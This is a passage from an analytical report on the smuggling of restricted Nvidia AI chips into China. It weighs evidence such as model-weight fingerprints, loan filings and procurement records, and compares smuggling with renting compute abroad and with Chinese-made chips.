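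BIS had tried to prevent this. Each buyer had to certify that it was within its annual limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days. The exemption did not cover sales through distributors or to companies with a Chinese parent. Someone using 59 shell companies would therefore have needed 59 false certificates, all sent to BIS, which investigates such violations. With enough staff, BIS could have searched the certificates for shared addresses and directors. CNAS's account of how cheaply smugglers set up shell companies, and how long investigators take to expose them, suggests BIS might not have found these companies in time.

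The objection that the danger was conjecture is mostly right. Anthropic asked the government to do a "comprehensive analysis" before choosing a lower limit, which implies that nobody had measured the risk. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling tall tales about smuggling. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions* also describes a letter in which Republican senators asked Trump to rescind the whole rule because of the uncertainty it caused American companies. Nobody could find out who was right about the exemption, because exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025 and the administration abandoned it that month.

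The exemption was also a loophole only in comparison with the rest of the rule. Before January 2025, and again after May, a seller generally needed no licence to send any number of H100s to a non-Chinese buyer in Thailand or Malaysia. If prosecutors are right, one company in Southeast Asia could order $2.5 billion of servers, so smugglers had little need for 59 buyers.

Another reason for smugglers to split orders is that sellers inspect large ones. Epoch AI quotes a report about a broker calling himself William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Splitting the order among several buyers might have avoided the inspection, so it is reasonable to look for small orders being combined.

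Exporters could send some weaker chips to China after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For these chips, BIS had already begun to ask whether they would go into a cluster and what the finished cluster's total computing power would be. The answers are more useful than the size of the order, provided that the buyer is truthful.

### Training one model across several sites

The easiest way to combine scattered chips is to move them to one site. A developer who buys 128 lots of 250 chips from Chinese dealers can have them all delivered to the same building. Training across sites matters when the lots have different owners or when no single building has enough power.

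In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, the sites combine their updates to keep the copies identical. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one set of updates at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second takes 16 seconds to send it. If the calculations for a step take ten seconds, the chips are idle for 16 of every 26 seconds, or more than 60 per cent of the time. Faster links solve this for those who can afford them. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, using its own high-speed network.

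Another solution is to communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for perhaps 500 steps. The sites then calculate how much each copy has changed from the common starting point, average those changes, apply the average to the shared model and begin again. With the same link and the same ten-second steps, the chips wait 16 seconds in every 5,000 or so, about 0.3 per cent of the time. Even a link of 1 gigabit a second, which takes nearly 27 minutes to send the updates, would leave them idle only about a quarter of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them may produce a worse model than exchanging updates after every step.

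Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023. They found that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though only with small models. In January 2025, Arthur Douillard and colleagues reduced the peak demand on the links by sending one part of the model at a time and compressing the updates. Two months later, Zachary Charles and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 10 billion parameters. Results got worse as they added copies of the model, but the penalty shrank as the models grew, so the method may suit training a large model at a few sites.

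In a much larger public test in 2026, participants connected over the internet trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶, and about 150 H100s in one room could have done the same work in 90 days. The experiment shows that a fairly large model can be trained over slow links. But the run fell far short of what a leading model requires, though companies may have done more than they have published.

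Grey-market lots would be hard to use for such a project. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, before allowing for any working space. A lot of 250 chips could barely hold one copy. The developer would also have to average 128 copies, while Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight. If the lots contained different chips, a site with A100s would take about three times as long as one with H100s to do the same work, so the developer would have to leave the faster sites waiting or give the slower one less work. Four sites with 8,000 similar chips each would be much more practical, but someone who can assemble 8,000 chips four times may well be able to put all 32,000 together.

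Scattered chips are better suited to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Most of the work is generating attempts, which separate groups of chips can do independently. Each group needs to receive a new copy of the model from time to time and send back text, which is a tiny amount of data compared with the model. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way, using contributors' chips around the world. Developers now use much of their computing power for this stage, so chips that are of little use in the first stage of training may still help produce a strong model.

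### Running a finished model

Running a trained model requires little pooling of chips, but it does require enough memory to hold the model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That is slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s, but well within the 1,128 gigabytes in one with eight H200s. A laboratory with a single smuggled H200 server could run the model for its own staff, with no special network and no more power than a small workshop uses.

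A company with millions of users benefits from larger groups of chips, since each chip can hold a smaller part of the model and serve more people at once. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes a basic unit of 40 servers, or 320 chips, for generating text. DeepSeek could put each unit in a different city and lose little efficiency. Such a unit is only slightly larger than the lots of 200 or 300 chips that one dealer said companies were ordering in 2024.

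## Evidence of restricted chips at work inside China

The largest groups of restricted chips in published records from inside China have roughly 300 chips. Reporters and officials have described much larger installations, but the evidence for those consists of building plans, anonymous statements and inferences from finished AI models.

### Trade statistics and the western deserts

*No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the largest claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China as a whole. An H100 server uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.2 million H100s, or 860,000 if it includes cooling. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026.

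Nanos and colleagues point out that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipped first, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Their price evidence is more useful. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost a small fraction of that, so many of these machines probably held AI chips. But customs records can't show which building a server went to or whether anyone switched it on.

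The largest plans for particular sites are for data centres in the western deserts. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai. It based this on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. Most of the chips were to go to a single compound in Xinjiang. If the compound received 58,000 H100s and its owner could link them all, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 50 days.

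The documents recorded the companies' plans, but not how they would get chips that nobody could lawfully sell them. At $50,000 each, 115,000 chips would cost almost $6 billion, and they would equal two-thirds of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024. Developers and local governments may have had reason to exaggerate, since an ambitious plan can help attract investment and cheap electricity.

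People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg that there were probably about 25,000 restricted chips in all of China. That figure is far below the published estimates and may include only chips that officials had traced. Even so, it suggests that US officials did not know of any finished site on the scale of these plans.

### DeepSeek and the dismantled data centres

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the method alleged by unnamed sources. In this account, buyers installed the chips in data centres in countries that permitted their sale, and companies that develop server equipment inspected them. Someone then took the installations apart and shipped the chips to China. Only a later visit would have shown the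 inspectors that the chips were gone.

Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek*). The alleged scheme, building a data centre just to take it apart, would take a lot of work. Three months after Nvidia's denial, prosecutors in the Supermicro case alleged that the defendants had filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors. That allegation makes the elaborateness of the DeepSeek scheme a poor reason to dismiss the story, though it doesn't show that the story is true.

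In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, and that the chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia. This is the most specific public claim that a leading developer has trained a model on smuggled chips inside China. The official was anonymous and did not say how the government got this information.

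### What the models' weights reveal

In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), an earlier attempt to document Chinese companies' hardware, Gupta, Walker and Reddie said they had the first concrete public evidence of how leading Chinese developers evade the controls, with Tencent as their main example. Their evidence of smuggling is weaker than this suggests, because Chinese companies had lawfully bought many chips before BIS restricted them, and the paper also discusses Tencent's use of the H20, which was legal at the time.

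Blackwells are a better test because no Chinese company could have stockpiled them before the controls. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that six models from four Chinese companies showed signs of having been created on Blackwells. According to Owen's *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (2026), TechCrunch describes Unemployment Labs as a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue.

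The method uses a model's published weights, or parameters. Before training starts, the developer sets these weights to random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of numbers on a chip with a different number of cores. B200s and B300s have 148 cores, while GB200s and GB300s, the versions that Nvidia sells in large racks, have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original ones. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for any that matched the traces.

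With so many attempts, some combinations will match by accident. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the researchers reproduced two of the Blackwell matches on physical chips. Older models from the same four companies match Hopper chips, as do the newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others.

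It is less certain that the chips that generated the random numbers also trained the models, because a developer could generate the initial numbers on one machine and train the model on another. But it is unlikely that four companies all did this with Blackwells in the same year. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same traces, though the researchers ruled this out for one DeepSeek model and thought it very unlikely for the others. Those AMD chips are also restricted.

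Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwells each run needed from the size of the model and the amount of training data, assuming most of the runs lasted two to three months. The same calculation for DeepSeek's older V3 model gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek has said it used 2,048. The last column below converts the best estimates into H100s, counting each Blackwell as two and a half.

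| Model | Developer | Blackwells, best estimate | Full range | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 5,000–6,250 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 5,000–7,500 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 2,750–4,125 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 2,500–3,750 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 1,250–1,500 |

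Kimi K3.1-Pro, the sixth model, starts from the same seed as K3 and may be a further-trained version of it.

The highest estimate for Kimi K3 is 8,000 chips, equivalent to 20,000 H100s. That is fewer than the 32,000 needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. So these companies could have trained some of China's best models with a very small fraction of the hardware that smugglers are thought to have brought in. The estimates cover only the final training runs, and the developers must have used more chips for experiments and for serving customers.

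The weights do not show whether the chips were in China or abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had said in 2025 that smuggling got too much attention, alleged both in July 2026. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, adds that buying the servers would have meant getting around China's import controls as well as the American rules.

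Kimi K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, which is consistent with Kratsios's account but equally consistent with Moonshot having trained the whole model in Thailand. Moonshot does seem to have looked for chips abroad. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a plan to use Blackwells in Indonesia after BIS restricted remote access in November. The weights are therefore strong evidence that Chinese developers used Blackwells, but weak evidence that anyone smuggled the chips into China.

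### Chips in loan documents

The best evidence of Nvidia Blackwell chips at a named site in China comes from companies that used the chips as collateral for loans. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Business Times, describes filings about a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The centre has ties to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed.

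The company Shanghai Shuoyao offered a GB300 rack, which holds 72 chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The filing gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database, finding that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Gigabyte would not name the buyer but said that it obeys the law. Nobody has explained publicly how the rack got to China.

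Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. The first licensed H200s did not reach China until August 2026, so its H200s are very unlikely to have been imported under a US licence. If the 32 servers held eight chips each, the two companies together had 256 H200s and at least 72 Blackwells.

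The loan amounts are plausible. At $300,000 to $400,000 each, 32 H200 servers would be worth about $10 million to $13 million, close to the size of Kezhan's loan. Shuoyao's loan is harder to explain if the rack was the only collateral. In June 2026 an eight-chip B300 server sold in China for about $1 million, and at the same price per chip a 72-chip rack would cost about $9 million. Shuoyao may have pledged other equipment too.

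Loan filings are good evidence because a lender wants to know that it could seize and sell the collateral. But borrowers sometimes pledge things they do not have, and a fraudster could copy a serial number from a rack elsewhere. The filings also do not prove that Megaspeed supplied anything. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

Similar documents appear to link restricted chips to Moonshot. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 B300 servers, which would hold 256 chips. According to Grunewald, a drone distributor owns the servers, and its supplier was part of an online liquor seller. Neither company has an obvious reason to own AI servers worth about $32 million at the June price.

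Moonshot disputes the documents. It has a strong motive to deny renting restricted chips, because the US government could sanction it. The owner of the servers also had a motive to name a well-known tenant, since a lender would be more willing to finance machines with a reliable income. Without a payment record or a statement from the data centre, an outsider can't be sure which side is right.

Even if the documents are accurate, 256 chips are only about a tenth of what Unemployment Labs thinks Kimi K3 needed, and K3 matches a different kind of Blackwell chip. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, fits the documents better. It is built on older weights that match Hopper chips, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot could have made that part on a few dozen rented servers, in China or elsewhere.

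### Four servers on China Telecom's network

The Israeli security firm Lava came closest to observing restricted chips in operation. Liu reported in The Information (*Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*) that Lava had found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom.

*Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026), an article on the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu, identifies the software as Nvidia's DCGM Exporter and says it was accessible without a password. Data centre operators use this program to monitor their chips for faults. It publishes information such as each chip's model, temperature and workload, which a chip can supply only if it is installed and powered. Somebody could fake the page, but it is hard to see why they would.

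Tom's Hardware reports that Lava could not establish where the chips were. China Telecom sells network connections and data centre space to other companies and also operates abroad, so an address on its network does not prove that it owned the chips, or even that they were in China. The four servers might be the whole installation or a few unprotected machines in a much larger one.

| Installation or user | Restricted chips | Evidence | Did anyone see them running? |
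|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai | More than 115,000 planned | Approvals, tenders and company filings | No |
| DeepSeek, possibly in Inner Mongolia | 2,000–2,500 Blackwells for its largest known run | Anonymous official for the place; published weights for the type of chip and the estimate | No |
| Yangtze River Delta Project, Shanghai | 72 GB300s, a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers | Loan filings and one serial number | No |
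| Servers reportedly rented by Moonshot | 32 B300 servers | Financing filings, which Moonshot disputes | No |
| China Telecom's network | 32 B300s | Open monitoring software | Yes, remotely, but their location is unknown |

### Universities and research institutes

Chinese public institutions publish records of many of their purchases, so small orders are well documented. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips in these records, bought for about $30,000 each. According to its report *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. The chips were often one item among many in a large order, and the sellers were often regional companies with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

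The four examples that C4ADS describes in detail are weaker evidence than the total suggests. Only one is a completed purchase of a stated number of restricted AI chips. There, a research academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Peking University's Health Science Centre bought networking equipment, storage and a Huawei server for medical AI. Shanghai Maritime University had only invited bids, for two A800s and ten gaming cards, to help control a container terminal remotely. Minzu University bought a facial recognition server for a "smart classroom", but the summary does not name the server's chips.

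Buying old chips also does not prove recent smuggling. Exporters could legally ship A100s to China until October 2022 and A800s until October 2023, so a Chinese dealer might have sold the academy four chips from old stock. H100s or H200s would be much stronger evidence of recent smuggling.

The buyers' military ties vary too. C4ADS calls Peking University's links to the defence industry indirect. It is concerned about Shanghai Maritime University because the university has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer. All four stated purposes are civilian. A university could use the same chips for other work after the contract ended, but the documents don't show that any did.

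The 50 shipments C4ADS traced were somewhat larger. They averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server, so together they may have contained 300 to 500 chips. The shipping data help explain how small dealers get their stock, but they do not show who ended up using it.

Yang reports that procurement records show purchases of Nvidia chips by universities that the United States has blacklisted. In January 2024, Reuters found that Harbin Institute of Technology had bought six A100s to train a deep-learning model and that the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China had bought one. Both are on the Entity List. These universities do a lot of defence research. Selling to them is harder to excuse than selling to an ordinary university, because the US government has publicly named them.

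### Would China's armed forces depend on American chips?

Nvidia replies that China's military would not want to rely on American technology. The small numbers above seem to support this. All 56 chips would fit in seven servers, and they are about one in 8,000 of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

But public contracts are a poor measure of military use. A weapons laboratory that buys restricted hardware has strong reasons to keep the order secret, and armies everywhere classify some purchases. The records therefore give only a minimum for institutions that publish what they buy, and provide almost no information about the rest.

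The Chinese military bought American chips when it could get them easily. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied its public purchase records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs. The controls have since given it a much stronger reason to switch to Chinese suppliers, so these records are only partial evidence of what it does now. In the 2024 Reuters investigation, however, a military unit in Wuxi was among the organisations seeking A100s and an H100.

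Nvidia's argument is strongest for equipment that an army would have to replace during a war. A commander would be unwise to build an air defence system around a part that only an enemy can supply. But a research laboratory can use smuggled chips for several years to design an aircraft or train a model, and then run the finished model on Chinese hardware. It would keep the results even if the supply of Nvidia chips stopped.

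Such a laboratory would also not need many chips. One H200 server can run a large trained model, and a few servers can adapt a smaller one to analyse satellite images. The low numbers therefore do not show that military use is harmless, but there is also no good public evidence that it is extensive. The most serious allegation is in the new Supermicro indictment, in which prosecutors say that a company owned by one defendant develops parts for missiles and radar. They have not proved the charges, and the defendant's ownership of that company does not establish what the servers were for.

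### Russia and Iran

One reported shipment to Russia was larger than any documented installation of smuggled chips in China. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade data, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers of a type built for AI, worth about $300 million, between April and August 2024. If each server held the usual eight chips, the total would be nearly 9,000, though some of the chips may have come from AMD. The data did not show who used the servers. Much less is publicly known about Iran, and there is no reliable public count of the chips there. Almost any Nvidia AI chip in Iran must have been diverted, because of the US embargo.

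### Has anyone confirmed a large smuggled cluster?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that China has a cluster of thousands of chips built mainly from smuggled ones. The strongest candidate is DeepSeek's alleged site in Inner Mongolia. The model weights support the claim that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, but only an anonymous official has said they were at that site. To confirm such a cluster, someone would have to show that the chips were in China, that they worked together, and that most were not acquired under a licence or through an earlier lawful sale.

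The lack of confirmation is weaker evidence against small clusters than against large ones. The 2,500 Blackwells that DeepSeek may have used for its largest run would fit in about 35 racks and draw perhaps 5 megawatts. They could occupy part of an ordinary data centre, where satellite images would show nothing unusual. Several clusters of this size could easily exist without the public knowing.

A smuggled cluster of 100,000 chips is much less likely to have escaped notice. Satellite images still could not show whether the building contained Nvidia or Huawei chips, but the owner would have had to buy billions of dollars of hardware through dealers who talk to reporters, and hire many people to install and repair it. Investigators have found evidence of deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars and of single racks in Shanghai, so they would probably have found more evidence of a cluster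 that size by now than the plans from 2025.

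## How smuggling compares with renting abroad, licensed sales and Chinese chips

A Chinese developer that can rent a large cluster in Malaysia does not need a secret one in China. Many analysts therefore hold a third view, that smuggling is real but Chinese developers get much of their best computing power lawfully. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that the controls on buying chips seem to be working, because China will own less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States in 2026. But King thinks renting could already add more than 60 per cent to what Chinese companies have. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, Jensen Huang told the Senate in December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and called remote access "a feature of the last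 policy".

### How renting works

In a typical arrangement, a company with no Chinese parent buys Nvidia servers and installs them in a data centre in Southeast Asia. A Chinese tenant reserves them, often for five to seven years, then uploads its data and code and downloads the finished model. The tenant never imports hardware, and Nvidia can service the machines as usual. Until the November 2026 rule, such a deal generally needed no US licence.

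INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented 32 GB200 racks from an Indonesian firm, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. At 72 chips a rack, that is 2,304 Blackwells. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, says this is enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The second claim is probably wrong, because Unemployment Labs' best estimate for the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models, was 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells. INF Tech had about as many chips, though it may lack Moonshot's skill.

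Larger companies have rented far more. Tan reports that in December 2025 the internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. These are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. If they all work as one cluster, Tencent could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 77 days. The price is $80,000 a chip, while a smuggled B300 server cost about $125,000 a chip in China in June 2026. Tencent will not own the chips when the contract ends, but it does not have to find a building or a repair shop, or risk losing the shipment.

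ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is probably the largest tenant. SemiAnalysis has called it the biggest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. The two companies' largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, could eventually reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s, or about 625,000 H100s. That would give ByteDance almost as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in two years. Rogelberg also reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwells inside the United States by the end of 2026. The estimate's range is 10,000 to 200,000, and some of those chips may serve TikTok's American business rather than train Chinese models.

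ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. It seems to confuse traffic between the chips with traffic between the developer and the data centre. The chips have to exchange results many times a minute, but they do so inside the data centre. The developer in China only has to deliver the training data and collect the model, and a delay of a fraction of a second affects neither. Engineers can carry data that are too bulky to send over the internet. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes engineers flying abroad with suitcases of hard drives.

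Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad are a more serious obstacle. They make chips rented abroad less suitable for serving users in China, which gives companies a reason to want chips at home as well.

### How much Chinese companies rent

King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents abroad. For the upper figure, King starts with the 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts the chips that went to China or to companies that don't rent them out, those that American AI developers use, and a further amount for other owners. That leaves about 9 million for rent, and Chinese companies would have to rent all of them to reach the upper figure. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it.

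ChinaTalk's central estimate is just over 1 million, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up known projects and allows for unreported ones. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's figures imply a similar or larger amount. The center estimates that data centres in the United States provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access, and that ByteDance accounts for most of this share. ByteDance's 60,000 Blackwells equal about 150,000 H100s, so the total would be equivalent to between 1.2 million and 2.3 million H100s by the end of 2026.

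These estimates probably rely on many of the same press reports, so their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

### Chinese-owned companies in California

Renting is supposed to keep the chips under the control of an owner outside China. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's American customers have Chinese owners. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) identifies the companies as RiCloud AI and Aivres and adds that the US government has not accused either of wrongdoing.

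RiCloud AI, which runs data centres from San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech. Faisal (2026) reports in *CBS Investigation* that RiCloud AI has priority access to chips and technical support as one of Nvidia's preferred partners, and that Nvidia counts its purchases as domestic American sales. Aivres has ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. BIS put six more Inspur subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2025 but did not name Aivres. Asia Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that Inspur held 33 per cent of Aivres, below the 50 per cent threshold at which a later BIS rule would have extended the restrictions to it automatically.

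CBS News also found that some of these Chinese-owned companies had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Epoch AI notes that Aivres reportedly supplied Megaspeed, which rented chips to Alibaba.

Whether exporting the chips required a licence may depend on whether a company sold or leased them. A sale within the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a Chinese parent. If that buyer then sold the chips to a Malaysian company before the November 2026 rule, the shipment generally needed no licence. If it instead kept the chips and leased them out in Malaysia, BIS says a licence was required, because the chips would still belong to a company with a Chinese parent. The CBS findings suggest that Nvidia's list of American customers does not reliably show who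 controls the chips, but they are not evidence that the chips reached China.

### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's estimate from spring 2026 is the most useful basis for comparison because it includes rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. The table splits ChinaTalk's figure for lawful imports in two and adds Grunewald's estimate of the licensed H200s that arrived later that year.

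| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| H20s bought lawfully | 224,000 | Not given separately | 8% |
| Other lawful imports (mainly A100s, A800s and H800s) | 239,000 | Not given separately | 8% |
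| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | **100%** |
| Licensed H200s that reached the mainland in 2026 | 40,000 | Not given | Not in the total |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, with about 650,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is rated at about three-quarters of the speed of an H100, and a 910B at about a third. Alibaba's chip company comes next with 470,000 much weaker chips, equal to about 70,000 H100s. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, but warned that rated speed may not match real performance. If Huawei's software wastes much of that speed, the smuggled share of useful computing power is higher than the share in the table.

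By contrast, counting chips by arithmetic speed probably understates the H20's usefulness. An H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has fast, plentiful memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for their H20s, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, while one buyer agreed to pay $50,000 for a smuggled H100. They are unlikely to have paid so much more for arithmetic speed alone. If each H20 is worth one H100 for running models, these lawful purchases added at least twice as much capacity for that purpose as smuggling did, even on Epoch AI's higher estimate of the number smuggled.

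Licensed H200s have so far added little to China's computing power. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold none by late February, more than two months after Trump said he would allow the sales. King gives a reported cap of 75,000 chips per customer, which would allow ten approved buyers 750,000 in total. Grunewald thinks 40,000 have arrived, about 5 per cent of that total. Beijing could change this quickly. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, letting them into the mainland would add nearly as much computing power as all smuggling through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

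According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop, or a quadrillion operations a second, in 16-bit arithmetic, so this would equal about 1.6 million H100s. That is reasonably close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million inside China, which excludes rented chips. The comparison is rough, though, because the official figure would equal only 800,000 H100s if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, and officials may not have counted smuggled chips.

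### A third, a sixth or almost half

Published claims about smuggling's share of China's computing power look contradictory mainly because they divide by different totals.

| Estimate | What it counts | What it divides by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 660,000 smuggled | Leading AI chips sold worldwide, about 20 million | 3% |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 smuggled | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in Chinese hands, about 1.8 million | About a third |
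| ChinaTalk | 452,000 smuggled | Chips that Chinese companies own or rent, 2.8 million | 16% |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 smuggled and 1.03 million rented | The same 2.8 million | 52% |
| Grunewald | Smuggled and rented | Owned and rented chips | Almost half |
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Capacity that China acquired in 2024 | 10% for training, 6% for running models |

(All the totals except CNAS's are in H100-equivalents.)

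Epoch AI's figure of a third for the smuggled share leaves out rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits each chip to the cloud company that owns it, whoever uses it, so a Blackwell that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as American. The data also leave out the smaller Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI's sources give about 1.16 million H100-equivalents of lawful Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in China. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to 1.8 million and makes the smuggled share 36 per cent. Adding ChinaTalk's figures for the smaller makers and for renting raises the total to about 3 million and lowers the smuggled share to 22 per cent.

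Grunewald's numerator includes rented chips, so his denominator must as well. His "almost half" is slightly below the 52 per cent that ChinaTalk's figures imply, perhaps because he was writing in November 2026, after Huawei had delivered more chips and the first licensed H200s had arrived. On ChinaTalk's numbers, more than two-thirds of the combined smuggled and rented amount is rented, so his figure should not be described as the smuggled share.

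CNAS (2025) measured one year's additions, not China's accumulated total. It gives a lower share for running models than for training, as one would expect from the H20's fast memory.

To assess what Chinese developers can do, it is best to compare smuggled chips with all the computing power those developers own or rent. The public evidence supports a range of 250,000 to 700,000 smuggled chips, or about 10 to 23 per cent of that total. Smuggling is a substantial source, but smaller than either renting or Chinese production.

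### "A drop in the bucket"

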